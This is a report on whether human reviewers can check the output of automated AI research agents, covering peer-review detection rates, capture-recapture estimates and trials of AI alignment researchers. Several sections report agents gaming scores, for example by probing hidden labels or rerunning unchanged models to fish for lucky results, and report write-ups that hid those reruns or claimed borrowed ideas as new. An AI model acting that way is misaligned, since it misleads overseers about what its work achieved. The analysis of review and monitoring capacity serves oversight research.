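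Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions as a natural experiment. They tracked how each examiner's decisions changed over a series of promotions as the time allowance fell. This avoids the main weakness of the studies of radiologists and journal reviewers, which compared people who took longer with other people who were quicker. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that the data covered 1.4 million applications.

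With less time, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more patents, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Patent Progress (2018), a site that campaigns for longer examinations, puts the difference between a junior grade and a senior one at 20%, after allowing for experience. The lower quality of the extra patents suggests that senior examiners had not simply become better at recognising good applications, because then the patents they added should have been at least as good as the rest.

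The study still measures decisions rather than missed errors, and a promotion can change more than the time allowance, for example by giving an examiner more freedom to decide without a supervisor. Its result also depends on patent law, which requires the office to presume that an application qualifies unless the examiner finds a reason to reject it. An examiner who runs out of time will therefore tend to grant the patent. A journal editor, by contrast, can reject a paper after a hurried and lukewarm report. A team that adopts an AI agent's results unless a reviewer objects is in the same position as the patent office, so time pressure on its reviewers will lead to more approvals.

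More time would also cost money. A critic quoted by IPWatchdog points out that challengers often spend more than $1 million to invalidate a patent, and that nobody should expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000. The critic is right about perfection, but Frakes and Wasserman found that even moderate cuts to an allowance of around 19 hours affected examiners' decisions. This makes it doubtful that technical review in general stops benefiting from more time after three hours.

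### Limits on submissions

Institutions that can't find more reviewers have begun to restrict how much people can submit. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the limit, calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

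Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv rose again in October, to a record 42,152. One month's total is little evidence of what would have happened without the cap. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out a day after the announcement that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so members of a large group can take turns submitting. In any case, arXiv's volunteer moderators decide whether a paper belongs on the site and do not referee it.

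STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, referees its papers, and for 2027 it limits each author to five. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the limit is meant to let the committee keep having meaningful discussions of each paper. The two previous conferences had about 800 submissions each. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions.

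The committee has 99 members, which works out to about 17 papers each. A committee of the same size would have had 8 papers per member the year before. STOC's call for papers allows 13 weeks between the deadline and the decisions. Editors of mathematics journals reported giving one referee about that long to check one 20-page paper.

Authors must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of them explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, which could save them a lot of reading. The video tests whether the authors understand their paper, but an author can clearly explain a flawed proof.

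The machine learning conference ICLR has set looser limits. An author may appear on up to 20 submissions, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the year before. A stricter rule allows new authors one paper if nobody on it is qualified to review for the conference. About a fifth of submissions in 2026 came from such teams. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. According to STOC's document, ICLR still received 60,000 papers for 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier. If each paper got three reviews of 2.4 hours, reviewers would need 432,000 hours, up from 144,000.

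These counts are good evidence that people are submitting work faster than institutions can find reviewers. They don't measure what share of errors reviewers catch. ICLR's organisers say that checking whether a paper's evidence supports its claims can take a huge amount of work. Stricter limits could restore the reviewing time each paper used to get, but the *BMJ*'s reviewers had three weeks for each test paper and still missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

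## What adding reviewers or narrowing their task achieves

A team that worries about what one reviewer misses can ask more people to read the same work. The simplest estimate of the benefit supposes that every reviewer has the same chance *p* of finding an error, and that one reviewer's success has no connection with another's. All *k* reviewers then miss the error with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

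1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At *p* = 0.3, close to the detection rate for major errors in the *BMJ* training trial, one reviewer finds 30% of the errors, two find 51% and four find 76%. The second reviewer adds 21 percentage points and the fourth adds 10.

Extra reviewers also take time from other work. Suppose four reports contain ten errors each. Four people who all read the same report find between seven and eight of its errors but leave the other three reports unchecked. If each person reads a different report, they find 12 errors in total but leave about seven in every report. Putting several people on one report makes most sense when someone is about to rely on its result.

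### Errors that every reviewer misses

The formula overstates the gain when some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a piece of work contains 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and a reviewer has a 55% chance of finding each easy error and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. One reviewer still finds 30 of the 100 on average, but additional reviewers help much less than the formula implies.

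| Reviewers | Found if all 100 errors are equally hard | Easy errors found (of 50) | Hard errors found (of 50) | Total found with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 2 | 51 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 4 | 76 | 48 | 9 | 57 |
| 8 | 94 | 50 | 17 | 67 |

These reviewers don't talk to each other, but they miss many of the same errors. After four reviews, 41 of the 43 remaining errors are hard ones, and a fifth reviewer would find only about three more.

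*An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992) shows how large the effect can be. Nine teams separately searched for faults that the researchers had planted in a description of what a program should do. Each team consisted of three graduate students, according to *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000). The average team found 35% of the faults, and all nine together found 78%. If all the faults were equally hard to find, the formula would predict 98% for the nine together, so they missed about ten times as many faults as predicted. Differences in skill between the teams can't explain the gap, because for the same average they would make the predicted figure even higher.

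Reviewers who know about each other may do even worse. Boodoo and colleagues cite research on groups in which people put in less effort because they expected others to do the job.

### Larger teams at Lucent

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested team size on real work at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for telephone-switching software. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned 88 inspections to teams of one, two or four reviewers, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some code went to two teams of one or two people, and in some of these cases the code's author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began.

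| Comparison | Defects found per line | Reviewers' effort | Working days until the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers instead of one | More | More | No difference |
| Four reviewers instead of two | No difference | More | No difference |
| Two teams of two instead of one team of four | No difference | No difference | No difference unless the author made repairs in between |
| Two teams of two, with repairs in between instead of without | No difference over the same period | No difference | About 20 instead of 10 |

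The last comparison includes only four inspections with repairs, because the researchers dropped that arrangement when it took too long. They concluded that a team could cut its reviewers from four to two and save a lot of effort without finding fewer defects.

Boodoo and colleagues dispute this. The formula implies that an extra reviewer with any chance of finding a defect must raise the average number found, so an experiment that detects no difference may be too small. In their simulation, an experiment with five teams of each size detected the advantage of four reviewers over two only 58% of the time, compared with 96% for an experiment with ten teams of each size.

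Porter and colleagues had 26 inspections by a single pair and 13 by a single team of four, but differences between pieces of code could easily hide the one extra defect that a larger team might find. The simulated teams all read equivalent documents, while each inspection at Lucent covered different code. Inspections found a median of 12 real defects per thousand lines, or three to four in a typical piece of about 300 lines.

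The meetings may also have cancelled some of the benefit of larger teams. Individual reviewers found as many defects when preparing for a team of four as for a pair, and they seldom found the same ones, so four lists should have contained more distinct defects than two. Porter and colleagues suspect that the larger teams threw out real defects when discussing the lists. However, only 13% of the issues reviewers wrote down beforehand were real defects, so most of the discarded issues probably weren't.

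Who reviewed the code mattered more than how many people reviewed it. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) analysed the same inspections further and found that the code and the people involved explained far more of the variation in defects found than team structure did. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on this research, attributes about 50% of the variation to the code and people and about 2% to team structure. A manager with one excellent reviewer may therefore gain little by adding three average ones.

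Large teams can also be worthwhile when each extra person finds little, if missed errors are expensive enough. Boodoo and colleagues asked 16 professionals to inspect an 18-page software design with 19 known defects, then combined their lists into every possible team of 2 to 15 people. They compared the cost of the reviewers' time with the cost of finding and fixing the defects later. Two reviewers were best only if dealing with a defect later cost less than four times what it cost an average reviewer to find one. When it cost nine times as much, with a one-hour meeting, the best size was 9 to 11.

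### Estimating what both reviewers missed

If two people review the same work separately, the overlap between the errors they find can be used to estimate how many they both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then check how many animals in the next catch are marked.

Suppose reviewer A finds *a* errors, reviewer B finds *b*, and *m* errors appear on both lists. If B is equally likely to find any error, B's share of A's errors, *m*/*a*, should match B's share of all the errors, *b*/*N*. Rearranging gives the total:

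*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

If two reviewers find 30 errors each, with 9 found by both, the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 9 = 100. Together they have found 51 different errors, so about 49 remain.

With the mixture of 50 easy and 50 hard errors, each reviewer again finds 30, but most of these are easy, so the overlap rises to about 15. The estimated total is then 60. The two lists contain 45 different errors, so the calculation gives 15 missed errors, when the true number is 55. A manager would believe that the reviewers had caught three-quarters of the errors, although they had caught fewer than half. Errors that nobody can find appear on neither list, so they can't raise the estimate.

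*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of capture-recapture on documents with known defects. The reviewers were software professionals at NASA. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four reviewers no version was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best versions, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had a median error of 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also reports that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. A later review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues), found that most evaluations favoured a version that allows for harder-to-find defects, but that the field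 lacked experience of using it in practice.

The method can also fail completely. Porter and colleagues tried it at Lucent and gave it up, partly because reviewers often found no defects in common, which makes the formula divide by zero. This can happen by chance, even if the reviewers don't have unusually different strengths. If a piece of code has five equally hard defects and two reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding any one of them, there is a 62% chance that their lists won't overlap.

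The estimates tend to be low, so a high one is a good reason to review the work again, but a low one may only mean that the reviewers all found the easy errors.

### Giving reviewers a narrower task

Another way to find hard errors is to change what reviewers look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review code with two security flaws, an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe encryption method. Participants who were told that the review was about security were eight times as likely to detect the flaws as those who got no special instructions. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code and its flaws.

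Narrowing one reviewer's task can help as much as adding reviewers. In the example with easy and hard errors, suppose one of two reviewers concentrates on the hard errors and finds 30% of them instead of 5%, while still finding 55% of the easy ones. The pair would then find 57 of the 100 errors, as many as four reviewers with general instructions would find.

An experiment with software specifications suggests that reviewers can concentrate on one kind of error without missing more of the others. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* describes the experiment, in which 48 graduate students worked in teams of three and some followed a procedure for finding one class of fault. According to *A Family of Empirical Studies*, these reviewers found more faults of that class than the other reviewers did, and just as many of the rest. Reviewers with an ordinary checklist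 did no better than those who had no set method.

### Inexperienced reviewers with a focused tool

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested how far a narrow task can make up for inexperience. After a short training course, 119 people who had never reviewed a randomised trial each used an online tool called COBPeer to check one medical paper about such a trial. The researchers asked them to take no more than 30 minutes.

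The tool covered eight parts of a trial report, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and what harms they recorded. For each part, the reviewer had to say whether the paper gave specific pieces of information. The reviewer also compared the paper with the trial's public registration to see whether the researchers had changed the main outcome. Chauvin and colleagues compared the reviewer's answers, and the comments from the journals' own reviewers, with the answers of two experts.

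The early-career reviewers found 86% of the incompletely reported items, compared with 20% for the usual reviewers. However, their specificity, the share of adequately reported items that they correctly left alone, was 61% instead of 77%. Including the check for changed outcomes gives these totals:

| | One early-career reviewer with COBPeer | The journal's reviewers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate items found (of 421) | 352 (84%) | 80 (19%) |
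| Adequate items wrongly flagged (of 650) | 241 (37%) | 131 (20%) |
| Share of flags that were correct | 59% | 38% |

The early-career reviewers were better at telling inadequate items from adequate ones, not just more willing to object. Their sensitivity (*d′* in signal detection theory) was about 1.3, while the usual reviewers' was about zero. About 39% of all the items were inadequate, so someone flagging items at random would have been right as often as the usual reviewers were.

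The comparison is unfair to the usual reviewers in one respect, because they had the whole paper to judge and nobody had asked them to check these nine items. It favors them in another, because each paper had 2.5 usual reviewers on average, and Chauvin and colleagues counted an item as found if any of them mentioned it.

For each paper, an early-career reviewer found about three real omissions and raised two false alarms, which the authors or editor would have to sort out. Accuracy varied a lot between items. Reviewers correctly judged whether a paper gave its trial registration in about 94% of cases. For harms, they flagged 97% of the inadequate reports but also 44 of the 48 adequate ones, so a flag on that item carried almost no information.

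Simply sending reviewers a list doesn't have the same effect. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials in which journals emailed reviewers ten items to check. The published trial reports covered 69.3% of the items adequately when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. For published trial plans, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. These trials measured the final papers, so reviewers may have noticed some omissions that authors didn't fix.

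An earlier trial with 115 papers, *Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* (2007), also found no significant benefit from suggesting checklists to reviewers, but adding a statistician to the reviewers did improve the papers. The statistician and COBPeer's users had a specific job, whereas a reviewer who is emailed a checklist has to fit one more task into the same few hours.

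COBPeer's users were also looking only for missing information and changed outcomes. A paper could pass all nine checks and still draw the wrong conclusion. Similarly, a checklist could help a junior researcher catch the scoring bug in the honesty experiment, but not a fault that nobody had thought to list. If the list takes up all of a reviewer's time, they can't look for other faults.

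## How much output automated alignment research produces

The number of reviewers a team needs also depends on how much work there is to check. Anthropic's two trials in 2026 give the best figures for alignment research, because the first recorded what the agents cost and the second also counted the methods they tried. Both trials used tasks with a numerical score. When other groups gave agents open-ended questions, the agents finished the work but experts thought poorly of it.

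### Nine agents in April

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a problem called weak-to-strong supervision to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which it calls automated alignment researchers. The problem simulates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model stands in for the human and labels training examples, getting some of them wrong. The automated researchers then have to train a stronger model on those labels so that it performs better than the weak one.

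Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by how much of a performance gap each method recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the strong model, or student, reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a method that gets the student to 75% has recovered 0.75 of the 20-point gap.

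The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working a total of 800 hours. They cost about $18,000 in inference (running the agents' own model) and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents may have achieved this for about the same money. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, which would cost about $17,000 at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid human researchers in its August trial. The comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

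The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose, or trained a model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the trial, the team detected and disqualified these entries, but it may have missed others.

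The figure of 0.97 is probably somewhat optimistic because scoring was unlimited. Results on new tasks are a better guide. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in maths but made coding results worse.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system for its commercial models. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the method that recovered 0.97 may never have been tested this way. One trial of one method isn't enough to show whether the agents' ideas work at that scale.

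### Ten alignment failures in August

The August trial covered more problems. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested agents on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct a small open model. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The score combined three to five public tests, and a method got zero unless it improved the model's results on every test.

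Chen and colleagues counted 1,601 methods, or about 160 per failure, ranging from 44 for reward hacking to 221 for sycophancy. Five agents working for 48 hours put in 240 agent-hours, so each method took an average of 1.5 agent-hours, or less where a team stopped early. Inference cost about $4 per agent-hour, or at most $6 per method on average. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips that trained the models, so it isn't comparable with April's $22.

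For a human baseline, Anthropic recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. At $150 an hour, an idea could cost up to $1,200. The researchers only wrote proposals, which Anthropic's team implemented, whereas the agents also wrote the code and ran the experiments.

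The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. This doesn't show that the agents were better researchers, because the humans had one attempt each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either, and they acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

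In two longer runs with much larger models, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. Each agent had eight chips instead of one.

| Model the agents trained | Agents | Length of run | Methods or trained models | Agent-hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, average for one failure | 5 | Up to 48 hours | About 160 | Up to 1.5 |
| GLM-4-32B | 12 | 7 days | 340 | 6 |
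| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 7 days | 227 | 9 |

In the two longer runs, an AI auditor tested every trained model in 548 conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This produced about 310,000 conversations in two weeks of agent work, besides the agents' own code and logs.

### What one method contains

A single method in the August trial includes a program that builds the training data and trains the model, a short paper, the trained model, a set of scores and a log of the agent's work. The agent writes the paper before training, so the paper contains no results. It explains the idea, cites at least five earlier works and describes the data and settings. The paper for the winning deception method is about a thousand words long and describes a mixture of 2,000 to 2,600 training examples of six kinds.

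The log can be much longer. It records the agent's actions and reasoning, including abandoned attempts. The AI monitor that searched the August logs for cheating couldn't read a whole log at once, so it split each one into chunks and summarised them in layers.

A reviewer could read the short paper in a few minutes, but to check the result they would have to go through the program, the training data, the scores and the log. Only the log shows whether the agent ran the same experiment several times and kept the best score.

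Understanding one good method may not take long. Wen and colleagues found that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the April agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. They expect this to change if agents keep optimising for scores alone, because some of the resulting ideas may be hard for people to follow.

### Methods tried and findings to rely on

Most of the 1,601 methods were steps in a search, and nobody would rely on them. Chen and colleagues reported one winning method for each of the ten failures, and many of the other methods were similar to the winners. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used the same general training technique.

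A search can also produce many methods and no useful finding. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents each tried to improve the score on a single test. They proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them. Of those, 405 passed checks for lost abilities and for refusals of harmless requests. Each team's scores rose on its own test, but when Chen and colleagues ran the three winning methods on tests the agents had not optimised for, the average change was close to zero.

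The ten winners in the main trial held up better. All ten failures improved on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But after training, all ten models were worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the automatic check on general abilities passed every model, and someone who read only the pass or fail verdicts would have missed the pattern. A careful reviewer would have objected, because ten drops in a row would happen only about once in a thousand times if a winner were as likely to gain as to lose.

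Reviewers can't ignore the losing methods completely, because they need to know how many were tried. The best of 160 noisy scores is more likely to be lucky than the best of five. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun an unchanged model hoping for a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported winner, though one reached the top three for its failure.

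### Lines of code and wrong statements in Kosmos

Agents in other sciences produce far more material per run. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question and works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers in an average run. It then condenses this into three or four reports, in which every statement cites an analysis or a publication.

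Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them independently, without seeing the system's code or sources. The scientists judged 79.4% to be accurate. At that rate, a report with 34 statements, the average of the three, would contain about seven inaccurate ones.

Scientists could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of the statements that combined or interpreted results were accurate. The sample was small, and the percentages imply that only 19 of the 102 statements were of this last kind. Still, these are the statements readers are most likely to act on and the hardest to check by rerunning code.

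The paper also estimates that one run does about four months of expert work, assuming that an expert would need 15 minutes to read each of the 1,500 papers and two hours for each of the 166 analyses. Academic groups who used Kosmos estimated about six months. Both figures estimate the effort saved, not how much useful knowledge a run produces. An expert might have read only 100 well-chosen papers.

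### Papers on open-ended questions

Alignment research also includes questions with no score to optimise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions from papers that human researchers had written but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for inference and a supply of computing time to write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

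They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was poor. They started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had first tried, but dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours after testing them on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers pointed out many weaknesses the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they stopped with more than half of their inference budget unspent.

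Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. However, in a repeat of one experiment, a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Bad papers can still take a lot of a reviewer's time. One grader found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important", even after the agents had rewritten their drafts to be clearer. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because this kind of grading takes an expert days. Six days of an agent's work produced a few minor findings that interested the graders.

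Agents in a test by the research group Epoch AI made their results look better than they were. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

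Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. In its notes, Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

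Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason is that Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a number, while these agents had to satisfy reviewers, but a handful of runs is too few to establish this.

Some results mix real progress with gaming. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 1.98 seconds to 1.828. Part of its apparent speedup came from exploiting the rules, and people had to regrade its solutions to find the real part. Rejecting everything suspicious would also have meant rejecting a new record.

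More recent models are better at everyday research work, but not yet reliable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards for human work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

### What would increase the volume

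METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled human. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives METR's figures as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

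The figures up to 12 hours are measurements, mostly on software tasks. From 2022 to 2025, the time horizon grew eight- to tenfold each year. If it grew ninefold again from 12 hours, it would reach about 108 hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time human work. This projection is weak evidence about open-ended research of the kind Kirgis and colleagues tested.

A longer time horizon would mainly make each piece of work larger. By definition, agents fail half of their attempts at tasks as long as their time horizon. If a team gave a hundred three-week projects to agents with a three-week horizon, about fifty would fail, and someone would have to find out which ones. A test can identify the failures when the tasks are crisp, but a person would have to read the work when they are fuzzy.

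The number of pieces of research depends more on price and computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. In an earlier issue, Stewart (2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Stewart also estimates that as many as nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models. That estimate is a projection of what the hardware could support, while the trends in capacity and price have already been observed.

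A company could raise output by running more agents. At the August trial's pace, a thousand agents would try 32,000 methods in 48 hours and cost about $192,000 in inference, not including the chips. Nobody has reported a run of that size, and the extra methods might add little. In the two week-long runs, none of the last 41 models trained in one or the last 112 in the other beat the best one the agents had already found.

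Making the agents faster would increase output less than adding agents, because faster agents would still have to wait for experiments to run. Training 160 models for half an hour each takes 80 hours, a third of the 240 agent-hours available for one failure. Even if the agents did everything else instantly, their output could at most triple unless training also became faster.

Harder problems would slow the agents further. Chen and colleagues expect some alignment failures to appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so one experiment could take days instead of half an hour. The agents would then try fewer methods, but the evidence for each would include days of a model's behaviour.

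## Comparing reviewers' capacity with AI output

In the August trial, five agents working for up to 48 hours produced roughly 150 scored methods for each alignment failure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that this is far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning each one. Nobody has measured how long an expert would need to check one. Suppose it takes five hours to read the short paper, go through the program and some of the training data, and search the log for repeated runs. Checking all 150 would take 750 hours, or nearly 19 weeks of full-time work for one person. A team would need 47 people to finish in two eight-hour days.

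The costs are just as uneven. At $4 per agent-hour, inference costs at most 5 × 48 × $4 / 150 = $6.40 per method, while five hours of expert review at $150 an hour cost $750. The five hours are an assumption, so the table shows other review times too.

| Hours to check one method | Hours to check 150 | Cost of checking one | Multiple of the inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | $150 | 23 |
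| 5 | 750 | $750 | 117 |
| 20 | 3,000 | $3,000 | 469 |

The multiples are somewhat too high because the $6.40 figure excludes the half-hour of chip time each method used. But a reviewer can do little more in one hour than read for plausibility, and even twenty hours is far less than the 104 hours an expert might need to grade one PaperBench attempt.

### Backlog and coverage

Suppose agents produce *P* items a week, each item takes *h* hours to check, and the reviewers have *R* hours a week between them. Then, as long as the reviewers can't keep up,

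coverage = *R* / (*P* × *h*)

growth of the backlog = *P* − *R*/*h* items a week

If a team starts one run of 150 methods every week and has four reviewers who can each spend 30 hours checking, their 120 hours are enough to check 24 methods. The next table shows what happens when the team triples the number of reviewers.

| | 4 reviewers | 12 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods checked per week | 24 | 72 |
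| Coverage | 16% | 48% |
| Unchecked methods after ten weeks | 1,260 | 780 |
| Time to clear them if the agents then stopped | 52 weeks | 11 weeks |

Coverage triples, but the backlog still grows by 78 methods a week, and the team would need 25 reviewers to keep up. The agents also aren't limited to one run a week. If they ran continuously, they would produce 525 methods a week, and the twelve reviewers would cover 14% of them, a smaller share than the original four covered when the agents ran once a week.

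Carlsmith points out that the research could continue while people check it, with reviewers stepping in only when they find a problem. This works if reviewers find problems soon. If the four reviewers read methods in the order they arrive, they will reach the tenth week's methods about a year late. The agents in the August trial could see and extend one another's code, so by then a year's work might depend on a faulty method.

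Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that human code review has become a bottleneck in its work. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, much of it written by Claude. At the same reading pace, someone who used to spend five hours a week reading a proportional share of that code would now need 40. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

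The bottleneck is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process. If a project takes 80 hours to produce and 20 to check, agents that produce it ten times as fast cut the total from 100 hours to 28. Even if they produced it instantly, checking would still take 20 hours.

Coverage is far lower when people monitor the agents' behaviour. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected companies' published figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised the rest. That is 0.05% of the flagged transcripts and no more than about one in a million of all transcripts. These reviewers look for misbehaviour, not research mistakes, and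 many flags may not need a person's attention. But if an incident produced 5,000 flags that did, reviewers would need 100 weeks to read them at the usual pace. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency, though it is unclear by how much.

Nobody has published a test of how much these reviewers catch. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes an earlier plan to give AI safety researchers faulty outputs and see whether they noticed, but its author now thinks the plan mostly wouldn't work as designed. Without such a test, any detection rate for alignment research has to come from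 another field.

### What a clean sample rules out

A team that can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose a share *q* of the items contain a serious flaw, and a reviewer who reads a flawed item notices the flaw with probability *d*. Each item in the sample then reveals a flaw with probability *q* × *d*. The chance of reading *n* items and finding nothing is

(1 − *qd*)ⁿ

To find the largest *q* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

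*n* × ln(1 − *qd*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *qd* is small, ln(1 − *qd*) is close to −*qd*, so

*q* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*)

A clean sample gives 95% confidence that the flawed share is below this limit, meaning that a higher share would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The next table gives the limit for a perfect reviewer, the 29% detection rate from the first paper in the *BMJ* training trial, and the 5% rate assumed earlier for hard errors.

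| Items read without finding a flaw | Limit if *d* = 1 | Limit if *d* = 0.29 | Limit if *d* = 0.05 | Hours at five per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
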